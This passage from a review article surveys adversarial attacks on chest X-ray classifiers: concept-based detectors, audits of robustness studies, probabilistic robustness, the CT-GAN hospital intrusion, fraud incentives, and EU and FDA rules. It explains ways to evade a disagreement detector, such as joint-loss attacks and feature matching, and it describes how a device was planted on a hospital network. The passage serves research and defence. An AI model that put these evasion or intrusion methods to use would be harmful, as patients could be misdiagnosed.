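| Effusion, same attack stopped early | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.34 | No |
| Effusion, attack on both models | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.02 | No |
| Old scar, no effusion, unaltered | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.63 | Yes |

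The attack that stops early evades detection without any knowledge of the concept model. If the hospital's diagnostic threshold is 0.5, a score of 0.45 already means "healthy", and the gap between the two models' scores is too small to raise an alarm. The software could instead flag every image on which the two scores fall on opposite sides of 0.5, but it would then also flag harmless pairs such as 0.48 and 0.52.

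### Are concept models harder to attack?

For chest X-rays, the main evidence is a March 2025 revision of the ClinicXAI paper, *Leveraging Expert Input for Robust and Explainable AI-Assisted Lung Cancer Detection*. Rafferty and colleagues ran several widely used attacks on ClinicXAI and InceptionV3. They report in the abstract that ClinicXAI was significantly more resistant, but give no figures there.

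ClinicXAI could score higher under attack without being more robust. In the 2024 version, its F1 score on clean images was 0.16 higher, so it would still lead if both models lost the same amount. The best version ended in a decision tree, which compares concept scores with fixed cut-offs. The tree's output is constant between cut-offs, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives FGSM or PGD no direction in which to change the image. An attacker can instead target the concept network directly, for example by lowering the score for "mass" and raising the one for "unremarkable". If the 2025 tests used gradients through a tree and did not include this attack, they would overstate the model's robustness.

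Experiments on other images suggest that a concept bottleneck can block some attacks but also gives the attacker a new target. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) introduced attacks that erase a concept from a bottleneck model's predictions or insert a false one. It found the models vulnerable, though adversarial training helped. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) attacked a complete pipeline on bird images, including the generator that draws them. The bottleneck model resisted changes to the generator's internal code better than an ordinary classifier did, but it was more vulnerable to changes in the concepts.

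*Birds look like cars* (2025) argues that bottleneck models are harder to manipulate than networks that compare an image with stored examples, because training a bottleneck model ties each concept to a label. It suggests that an attacker might do better by interfering with how developers generate and label the concepts. Such interference would matter most for concepts taken from text, which no one has checked image by image.

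### Do concepts reveal an attack?

The disagreement rule assumes that an attack changes the diagnosis but not the concepts. The detector cited in the CoRPA paper relies on nearly the opposite. In *Interpretable adversarial example detection via high-level concept activation vector*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that small perturbations greatly change the results of concept tests, and they use those changes to flag images. Both methods can work because Li's concept vectors come from the attacked network, while the disagreement rule can get its concepts from a separate network.

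Li's detector averaged over 95 per cent accuracy on ImageNet photographs. If it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean images, it would raise about twice as many false alarms as the noise test did with ResNet50V2 on radiographs. Accuracy on ImageNet doesn't show how well the detector would work on radiographs, where the concepts are subtler and the images are more alike.

Moore, Nakhleh and colleagues (2021) at Los Alamos National Laboratory raise a more basic doubt in *Explanations as Defense*. They started from the idea that an attack people can't see should not change the concepts that define an object. They attacked a ResNet on ImageNet with FGSM, PGD, PGD with momentum and Carlini-Wagner, and trained a linear model for each concept at each layer. They then compared concept scores for the original images, the attacked images and real images of the class the network assigned after the attack.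 When an attack changed the label from orange to lemon, for example, one of the concepts was "yellow".

Moore and colleagues concluded that the attacks may be semantic, meaning that they change the network's representation in ways that correspond to real concepts, and so may be harder to detect. They did not build a detector, so they report no detection rate. Their attacks were also untargeted. Untargeted attacks on ImageNet tend to change the prediction to a similar class, which could explain part of the result. A forum post, *analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing*, describes two possibilities. An attack may activate meaningful features, in which case the concept scores should follow the false diagnosis, or it may exploit fine patterns that the network has overfitted, in which case the scores need not follow it.

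Semantic attacks on chest X-rays would be a problem for any detector that compares the diagnosis with the classifier's own concepts. An attack that hid an effusion would also lower the classifier's internal score for fluid, so the diagnosis and the score would still agree.

A separate concept model avoids that problem only if it is accurate. Suppose an attacker hides effusions so well that the classifier gives these patients the same low score as healthy ones. The gap then depends only on p_c, so telling attacked images from healthy ones amounts to diagnosing effusion from the concepts. Even if the attack has no effect on the concept model, the detector's AUROC cannot exceed that model's diagnostic AUROC, which for XpertCausal averaged 0.80. If the scores of attacked and healthy images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC catches about 32 per cent of attacks at a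 false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The feature-based detectors in the previous section did much better against attacks that were not designed to evade them.

Better concept models would raise this limit. XpertCausal's AUROC for single findings ranged from 0.72 for consolidation to 0.87 for an enlarged heart, and was 0.91 for "unremarkable". But a concept model accurate enough to catch nearly every hidden disease could also replace the classifier.

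### Do concepts explain errors to clinicians?

There is better evidence that concepts give sensible explanations on clean images. Rafferty and colleagues compared ClinicXAI with CXR-LLaVA, a vision-language model that writes reports. ClinicXAI's top concept group captured 97.1 per cent of the concepts in the radiologists' reports, while CXR-LLaVA's reports captured 72.6 per cent, and only 48.3 per cent for patients with cancer. The comparison did not test whether a clinician given the explanation would notice a wrong diagnosis. Rafferty and colleagues list a formal evaluation by radiologists as the next step for XpertCausal.

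Thapa and colleagues use concepts to trace errors. Their software ranks the concepts by their influence on the diagnosis, tries every combination of "present" and "absent" for the top few, and looks for the smallest change that gives the correct diagnosis. In the worked example, it might show that switching on the effusion concept changes the diagnosis from healthy to effusion. That could help a developer see why a model failed, but the search requires the correct diagnosis, which a clinician faced with an attacked image doesn't have.

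An attacker can also separate the explanation from the diagnosis. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes a version of PGD that changes the predicted class while keeping the concept predictions fixed and the image looking the same. After each step, the software checks whether any concept is about to change, and if so it cancels or reverses the pixel changes responsible. The erasing and inserting attacks from 2022 do the reverse, changing the concepts but not the class. Either type of attack alone would create the mismatch that the disagreement rule is meant to catch. An attack on both is dangerous because the clinician then sees "healthy" beside low scores for fluid and a blunted angle, which looks like a good explanation.

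Hu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis*, address a related problem, which is that slight noise can change a model's most important concepts. They measure stability by the overlap between the top k concepts before and after a change:

overlap = (number of concepts in both lists) / k

The model counts as stable if, for every change up to a total size R, its top concepts overlap with the original ones by more than a set level and its predicted probabilities barely change. If four of the top five concepts stay the same, the overlap is 0.8. To achieve this stability, the software adds Gaussian noise to the image's internal encoding, removes it with a diffusion model and then calculates the concepts. The noise needed grows in proportion to R.

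Hu and colleagues tested the model on skin lesions, lung CT scans, blood cells and retinal scans, but not on chest X-rays. On the skin images, an ordinary network was 99.13 per cent accurate and an earlier bottleneck model 93.61 per cent. To avoid this loss, they give the final layer both the image features f and the concept scores Wf, where W is a fixed matrix. This removes the bottleneck. If the final layer applies weights A to the features and B to the concepts, its output is

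Af + BWf = (A + BW)f

which a layer without concepts could produce just as well. The diagnosis therefore need not depend on the listed concepts, however stable the list is.

### One perturbation, two outputs

Whether an attacker can fool both models with one image depends partly on what they share. Thapa and colleagues start with TorchXRayVision's DenseNet, keep its weights fixed, and use a linear map to connect its features to a medical vision-language model. They then predict ten concepts and derive the diagnosis from those. If a hospital compared this diagnosis with the DenseNet's own, both would depend on the same features φ(x). An attacker could choose any healthy radiograph x_h and search for a small change that minimises

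‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x_h)‖²

If the features end up close enough, both models will classify the image as healthy, even if the attacker doesn't know that the concept model exists.

Training the concept model separately, with its own encoder, helps, but the same attack can still fool both networks. Bortsova's experiments showed that attacks transfer better between Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 when both are pre-trained on photographs. XpertCausal's concept model is an Inception-v3 pre-trained this way, so if it were paired with a DenseNet-121 also pre-trained on photographs, the two would be less independent than their different architectures suggest.

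An attacker who has both models can add their losses together:

minimise L(f(x′), healthy) + μ · L(c(x′), concepts of a healthy radiograph)

Each step takes one gradient from each network, so if the networks are similar in size, the attack needs about twice as much compute as ordinary PGD. The attacker adjusts μ until neither model's output indicates the disease. It is unclear whether a perturbation of a few grey levels is enough to fool both models, though Carlini and Wagner needed little extra distortion to evade a separate detector network.

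The attacker can also choose a false diagnosis that fits the true findings. The radiologist's table for XpertCausal links opacities weakly to malignancy, pneumonia and cardiac failure, and pleural disease to five of the six labels. If the attacker changes pneumonia to cardiac failure, the false diagnosis could still explain every visible opacity, so the gap might be small even with perfect concept scores.

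An attacker can also keep the concepts and the diagnosis consistent by redrawing the radiograph with a generative model. If the redrawn image no longer shows the fluid and the angle is sharp, the concept model and the classifier can both be correct about the image but wrong about the patient. Comparing their outputs can't detect the change, so the hospital would have to check where the file came from or compare it with the original. If a radiologist can still see the fluid but both models miss it, a better concept model might catch the attack. CoRPA's images can't yet be used to test the rule because no clinician has read them.

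### When the models honestly disagree

Two models can disagree without any attack, and when attacks are rare this may be the biggest practical problem. In Thapa's results on 1,000 chest X-rays, the original DenseNet found 5 per cent of the consolidation cases and the concept model found 71 per cent. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 66 per cent of the radiographs with consolidation, even though they share an encoder. The same calculation gives at least 24 per cent for oedema and at least 10 per cent for an enlarged heart.

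Much of the disagreement on consolidation probably comes from poorly matched thresholds, since the two models had similar AUROCs (0.71 and 0.69). A hospital could adjust each model's probabilities on its own patients before comparing them. That wouldn't help in the worked example, where the concept model mistakes an old scar for another finding.

Labels taken from reports may also hide the problem during development. In XpertCausal's data, findings and diagnoses both come from phrases in the same report, so they rarely conflict. But patients can have a blunted angle without fluid, or an early pneumonia with no clear opacity.

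### Which replies have faced an informed attacker?

The search found no adaptive attack on a disagreement detector for chest X-rays, with or without a separate concept model. The closest test is in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, which attacked the whole pipeline from generator to diagnosis, but it used bird images and had no second classifier to compare the diagnosis with.

Adversarial training of the concept model is a reasonable addition, since an attacker would then need larger changes to the image to erase a finding. The 2022 study supports this for bottleneck models on their own. Smoothing, as in Hu's model, also protects against an informed attacker, within the same limits as certified smoothing of a diagnosis.

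The strongest practical argument for the rule may be that its alarms are easy to check. A radiologist can confirm or dismiss "healthy, but the left costophrenic angle looks blunted" in a few seconds, whereas a warning that the features lie far from normal gives them nothing specific to check. A false alarm therefore wastes less time, and some alarms will catch ordinary mistakes by the classifier. Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, use concepts to detect such mistakes. By ranking how strongly each concept responds to an image, they reduced the false positive rate of failure detection by 3.7 per cent on ImageNet and 9.0 per cent on a set of satellite images.

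## Audits of the experiments and evidence from hospitals

Most attack studies use one collection of radiographs, so their conclusions may depend on that choice. In a 2023 workshop paper, Ghamizi and colleagues set out to check this. They first reviewed the literature and found 16 peer-reviewed studies of chest X-ray classifiers from 2018 to 2021. Each used a single chest X-ray dataset. Nine tested only one network, nine reduced the diagnosis to two classes, and only five considered an attacker without access to the classifier's weights. Two tested a defence that Ghamizi and colleagues consider strong.

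### Rankings that change with the test

Their own experiment covers three datasets (ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and PadChest), seven networks and 18 diseases. Six are DenseNet-121s trained on different data, including one trained on all three datasets combined. The seventh network is a ResNet-50 trained on the same combination. The main attack was 25 steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255. The score was the overlap between the classifier's top k findings and the top k true labels.

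The table gives scores, in per cent, for the DenseNets on ChestX-ray14 images. The "transferred" columns show the average over the five attacks built on the other networks.

| Training data | Top finding, own gradients | Top finding, transferred | Top three, own gradients | Top three, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 13.78 | 15.74 | 21.41 | 21.68 |
| CheXpert | 1.62 | 1.36 | 6.28 | 6.21 |
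| PadChest | 8.25 | 9.45 | 34.94 | 35.21 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 8.16 | 8.18 | 27.94 | 27.19 |
| RSNA (a smaller US set) | 8.09 | 7.20 | 21.16 | 27.03 |
| Three datasets combined | 4.78 | 2.40 | 32.12 | 36.33 |

When each network is attacked using its own gradients, the ChestX-ray14 network ranks first for the top finding but fourth for the top three. The network trained on the combined datasets moves from fifth to second. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that mixing datasets makes networks less robust, but the top-three scores don't support that.

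The ranking of the networks also changed with the test images. On CheXpert images, the ChestX-ray14 network again led for the top finding, with 34.38 per cent. On PadChest images it came fifth, with 3.31 per cent, and the MIMIC-CXR network led with 17.47 per cent. The ranking of architectures also depended on whether the top finding or the top three were scored. On CheXpert images, the DenseNet trained on the combination beat the ResNet for the top finding (5.56 against 2.56 per cent) but lost to it for the top three (19.09 against 30.91 per cent).

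The paper gives no top-k scores for unattacked images, so it is doubtful how much of this is robustness. An attack that uses a network's own gradients should do much more damage than a transferred one, as it did in Bortsova's experiments. Here the two differ little for most networks, and the transferred attacks did more damage to the combined-data network's top finding. One explanation is that the attacks had little effect and the scores are close to what the networks would get on clean images. Ghamizi and colleagues also suspect that 25 steps were too few, because the top-finding score rose from 3.84 to 8.06 per cent as the budget grew from 0.5/255 to 4/255. These results therefore only weakly support their claim that earlier reports of 100 per cent success were far from true.

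Another problem with the top-three measure is that it depends on how ties are broken, which the paper doesn't explain. True labels are zeros and ones, so a radiograph with one disease has 17 labels tied at zero, and two of them must be chosen arbitrarily to complete the top three. A perfect classifier that ordered the absent diseases at random would score about 41 per cent on such an image.

### Several diseases, uncertain labels and unequal harm

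The reasons for new measures are more convincing than the measures themselves. A photograph in a standard benchmark usually has one main subject, but a radiograph can show several equally important diseases. If a classifier moves atelectasis from first place to second, behind an effusion that is also present, it has not made a serious mistake, but ordinary accuracy may count the change as an error.

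Radiologists also disagree. Ghamizi and colleagues cite a 1959 study that put the error rate for abnormal chest radiographs at 32 per cent. They also cite later work on the causes of error, which include favouring diagnoses that come to mind easily and looking for evidence that confirms a first idea. If two doctors disagree about the original image, an attack that moves the classifier from one doctor's answer to the other's may not have caused an error. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest comparing the classifier's top few findings with a consensus of practitioners.

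To account for unequal harm, Ghamizi and colleagues count how often each pair of diseases occurs together in ChestX-ray14. They then give every pair a weight C, which is high for pairs that rarely do. If y\* is the classifier's top finding before the attack and p_j its score for disease j afterwards,

RISK = Σ p_j · C(y\*, j), summed over all diseases j

Suppose the top finding was infiltration, and the weights are 0.1 for atelectasis and 0.9 for pneumothorax. An attack that produces scores of 0.8 for atelectasis and 0.1 for pneumothorax has a RISK of 0.17. Swapping the two scores raises the RISK to 0.73, though plain accuracy would count one error in both cases.

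The attacks steered towards rare combinations did more damage. In one version, they cut the ChestX-ray14 network's top-finding score from 13.78 to 2.69 per cent, more evidence that the first attack was far from the worst case. The ranking of the networks again depended on the measure. The PadChest network kept the highest AUROC and had the best top-three score, but it also had the worst RISK, at 0.27. The ChestX-ray14 network had the best RISK, at 0.17. Three of the six networks had an AUROC of exactly 0.50 in every version, which looks more like the result of unvarying outputs than of an attack.

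RISK is a poor measure of clinical harm because diseases that often occur together can still need very different treatment. An attack that pushes every disease score to zero also gets a RISK of zero, the best possible value, even though a sick patient would be reported as healthy. The paper mentions that the seriousness of a confusion could instead be judged by whether the diseases need similar treatment or by whether they belong to the same family. The treatment criterion seems closer to what a hospital needs, but it would have to be combined with a separate penalty for missed diseases.

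### What later studies adopted

The paper's recommendations are sound whatever one thinks of its scores:

- state a precise and realistic threat model
- state what data the target learned from, and how the attacker's substitute differs
- choose a measure that suits the task
- identify the risks of each error
- test defended models with strong attacks, including larger budgets

Later studies follow them in part. Lee, Wong and Ebadi tested six networks on two collections, but not against an attacker who knew about their detector. CoRPA scored pairs of diseases, but only on reports from a single hospital. Pal and colleagues reported results for 15 diseases and had a clinician check the labels, but left out the budgets of their FGSM and PGD attacks. None of the three weighted errors by harm to the patient. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* introduces a measure for chest images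 with several labels. It reports that changing one pixel can fool classifiers of nearly every type of medical image, but this never worked in Asgari Taghanaki's tests.

### The worst case and ordinary faults

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured probabilistic robustness, the chance that a classifier stays correct when an image is changed at random. The argument for this measure is that a hospital that has never seen an attack may care more about blurred or underexposed images.

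In a hypothetical comparison of two classifiers, every image has a harmful change within the attacker's budget for classifier A, but a random change within that budget causes an error on only one image in 10,000. For classifier B, 60 per cent of images have no harmful change within the budget, but a random change to one of the other 40 per cent causes an error one time in eight.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
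|---|---|---|
| Worst-case robust accuracy | 0% | 60% |
| Average probabilistic robustness | 99.99% | 95% |
| Errors from random changes, at 300 images a day | One in about 33 days | 15 a day |

A hospital would prefer B if it were worried about an attacker who has the model's weights, and A if it were worried about its old X-ray machine. If no change within the budget can cause an error, no random one can either, so average probabilistic robustness is never below worst-case robust accuracy. But high probabilistic robustness does not guarantee high worst-case accuracy, as A shows.

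In Zhang's tests on microscope slides, ResNet-50 was more accurate than ResNet-18 on clean images, but the two were almost equally vulnerable to motion blur.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation*, Jiu, Nijjer and colleagues (2025) simulated the graininess that appears when few X-ray photons reach the detector. The noise in a pixel of brightness I (from 0 to 1) has a standard deviation of √(I/N), where N is the number of photons the pixel would receive at full brightness. At a realistic low dose of 1,000 photons, that is about 5.7 grey levels for a mid-grey pixel, some 19 times the change per pixel that PGD needed to defeat Ma's pneumothorax classifier.

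Noise generally degraded classifiers less than networks that outline the lungs, but it lowered the AUROC for telling pneumothorax from atelectasis by as much as 0.355. The tests went down to ten photons per pixel, which Jiu and colleagues describe as a stress test, so the largest drops are weak evidence of performance on routine images. Errors in outlining the lungs could still affect a system like Lee's, which crops each image to the lungs before classifying it.

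Each measure in this literature suits a different question from a hospital:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How many diagnoses would survive an attacker who knows the whole system? | Robust accuracy under an adaptive attack, which gives an upper limit, and certified accuracy, which gives a lower one |
| How often will poor images cause errors? | Probabilistic robustness, with faults typical of the hospital's own equipment |
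| Would sick patients still come first in the reading queue? | AUROC on attacked images |
| Would a real finding stay near the top of a long list? | Top-k accuracy, with a score for clean images beside it |
| How much harm would the errors do? | Errors weighted by their effect on treatment, including missed disease |

### From the scanner to the classifier

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed account of how someone could reach the images, but it covers CT, which builds a three-dimensional scan from many X-ray views. Usually, a technician captures the scan at a workstation, which sends it over the hospital network to an archive called a PACS (picture archiving and communication system). Radiologists then retrieve it from the archive. The next table adapts this route to radiographs and adds a classifier that reads from the archive. The last column is an inference.

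| Point on the route | Who could alter the image | What they would probably know |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray room | Radiographer, through the patient's position, the view or the exposure | Some of the classifier's past answers |
| X-ray workstation | Technician, service engineer or malware | New images, and the weights if they are public |
| Cable to the archive | Anyone who can attach a device to it | New images and any unencrypted passwords |
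| Archive | Administrator, or an intruder with a stolen password | Old images, perhaps with the classifier's answers, which could train a substitute |
| Disc or transfer from elsewhere | Patient, outside doctor or clinic | Their own images |
| Classifier's server | Administrator or the vendor's engineers | The weights and any defence |

The people who can access the images are therefore often not the ones who know the classifier. Those at the last point know the most about it but need an adversarial example least, since they could change the diagnosis the software returns.

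Mirsky and colleagues tested the cable with a hospital's permission. They waited at night for cleaning staff to open the doors, then connected a small computer between the CT scanner's workstation and the archive network and hid it under a floor panel. Installation took 30 seconds, and they could control the device by Wi-Fi from a waiting room about 20 metres away. They then scanned a medical dummy. The scanner sent the images twice, once without encryption and once over a connection that should have been encrypted but carried readable data. Within ten minutes, the device had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

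This is strong evidence about one hospital's CT scanner in 2019, not about X-ray machines. The archive stores images from many kinds of equipment, so the same weakness could expose radiographs. Mirsky and colleagues learned from their enquiries that hospitals don't commonly encrypt this internal traffic, partly because old equipment can't handle encryption. They also found 842 archive servers exposed to the internet through a search engine for connected devices.

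They obtained images and passwords through the device, but no classifier weights. An attacker in that position could use a public model's weights if the hospital ran that model, or else rely on transfer, subject to the query limits of any black-box attack. Most experiments alter the small image that enters the network, but an attacker on the cable has to alter the full-size image in a way that survives whatever shrinking and rounding the software applies. A classifier may read the image soon after capture, which would favour a universal pattern prepared beforehand.

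Someone with this access might not use adversarial examples. Mirsky and colleagues trained a generative network to add or remove lung cancer in CT scans, without using a classifier's gradients. Three radiologists read 70 altered and 30 genuine scans. They diagnosed cancer in 99 per cent of the patients with added tumours and called 94 per cent of those with removed tumours healthy. After learning about the tampering, they still misdiagnosed 60 per cent of the first group and 87 per cent of the second. A lung cancer screening model got every altered scan wrong. A more robust classifier would not protect against these forgeries, because the visible evidence has changed. One advantage of adversarial examples for an attacker is that a radiologist who checks the image may still see the true diagnosis and suspect only the software.

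### Fraud by easier means

The most developed argument that somebody will attack medical classifiers is about fraud. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Science, 2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues point to the US billing system, where insurers use software to approve or refuse claims. They put medical fraud at $250 billion and describe "upcoding", in which a provider bills for a more expensive service than the one it performed.

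Their example of how this could lead to adversarial images is an insurance claim for removing a mole. Suppose the insurer pays only if a classifier labels a photograph of the mole malignant. A fraudster would first submit a photograph of another patient's mole. If the insurer began to check that images came from the right patient, the fraudster would then alter the right patient's image imperceptibly.

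The usual objection is that easier frauds exist, and it largely applies to this example. A clinic that wants payment for treating pneumonia can change a billing code or send someone else's radiograph without knowing anything about gradients. Finlayson made a similar point about violence to Axios in *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), saying that there are far more effective ways to kill a person. The objection is convincing for now, but only as long as the cruder methods work. Adversarial images become worthwhile once an insurer verifies whose image it has received and lets software make the decision.

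As a modest defence, Finlayson and colleagues propose calculating a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each image at the moment of capture and comparing it with the hash of the image the classifier receives. Changing a single pixel would change the hash. But so would ordinary contrast adjustment or shrinking, so the software would have to check the original file before processing it. The scanner would also have to sign the hash, because a device on the cable could otherwise replace both image and hash. These checks would not catch a patient swap or a misleading exposure, which happen before or during capture.

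Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that the same check would stop doctors from correcting the software's mistakes. A workaround changes the input so that the software gives the right answer, and it can be impossible to distinguish from an attack when nobody knows the true diagnosis. Slee adds that treating doctors as the likely attackers takes the insurer's side in a dispute where both sides have money at stake. Slee's objection is more persuasive for billing codes than for radiographs, because a radiologist who disagrees with a classifier can usually write a different report without changing the image, unless the insurer's software makes the final decision.

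### What a lack of reported attacks can show

The Science article states that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care. A summary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019) likewise states that adversarial examples had had no significant impact outside research. Both statements date from March 2019, so they are poor evidence about hospitals today.

Even a current record with no cases would be hard to interpret, because a successful attack leaves an ordinary-looking image and a wrong answer, and classifiers also give wrong answers when no one attacks them. If a department takes 300 chest X-rays a day, one in ten of which shows disease, a classifier that misses 5 per cent of the diseased images will miss about 550 a year. Chance alone will typically move that total by about 23 either way, so ten attacks that each hid a disease would not stand out.

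If each attack has a chance r of being recognised and reported, the chance of no reports after n attacks is (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is one half, ten attacks would almost certainly produce a report. If r is 1 per cent, 100 attacks would produce none 37 per cent of the time. An empty record is therefore evidence against frequent, conspicuous attacks, but not against rare or subtle ones. It also doesn't show that the classifiers are robust, because there would be no reports if nobody had tried to attack them.

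Hospitals could make such a record more informative by keeping signed originals and comparing them with the images their classifiers received. This would reveal changes made after capture, even when the diagnosis raised no suspicion.

### Current rules in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit a system's weaknesses. The measures under paragraph 5 must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples.

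*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws a similar distinction between adversarial and non-adversarial causes of unintended outputs. Measurements of probabilistic robustness would be natural evidence for paragraph 4, and results from adaptive attacks would be natural evidence for paragraph 5. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits a network intruder better than a clinic that alters its own images to support a claim, so it is unclear how far paragraph 5 covers the fraud described in the Science article.

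Article 15 sets no numerical threshold, and its requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, which the law firm CMS says include medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028. Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Developers therefore lack an agreed European standard for testing robustness.

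In February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its current final guidance on device security, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*. It recommends what manufacturers should submit before marketing a device, including devices subject to the legal requirements for "cyber devices". A separate draft from January 2025 covers AI-enabled devices and, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, lists model evasion, meaning inputs crafted to deceive a model, among the threats to them.

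That draft appears not to have been finalized. The security company Blue Goat Cyber still described it as a draft in October 2026. That same month, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer can have the FDA authorise certain planned changes in advance, then make them after approval without a new submission. If those changes included adversarial retraining, a developer could respond to a newly discovered attack without waiting for another review.
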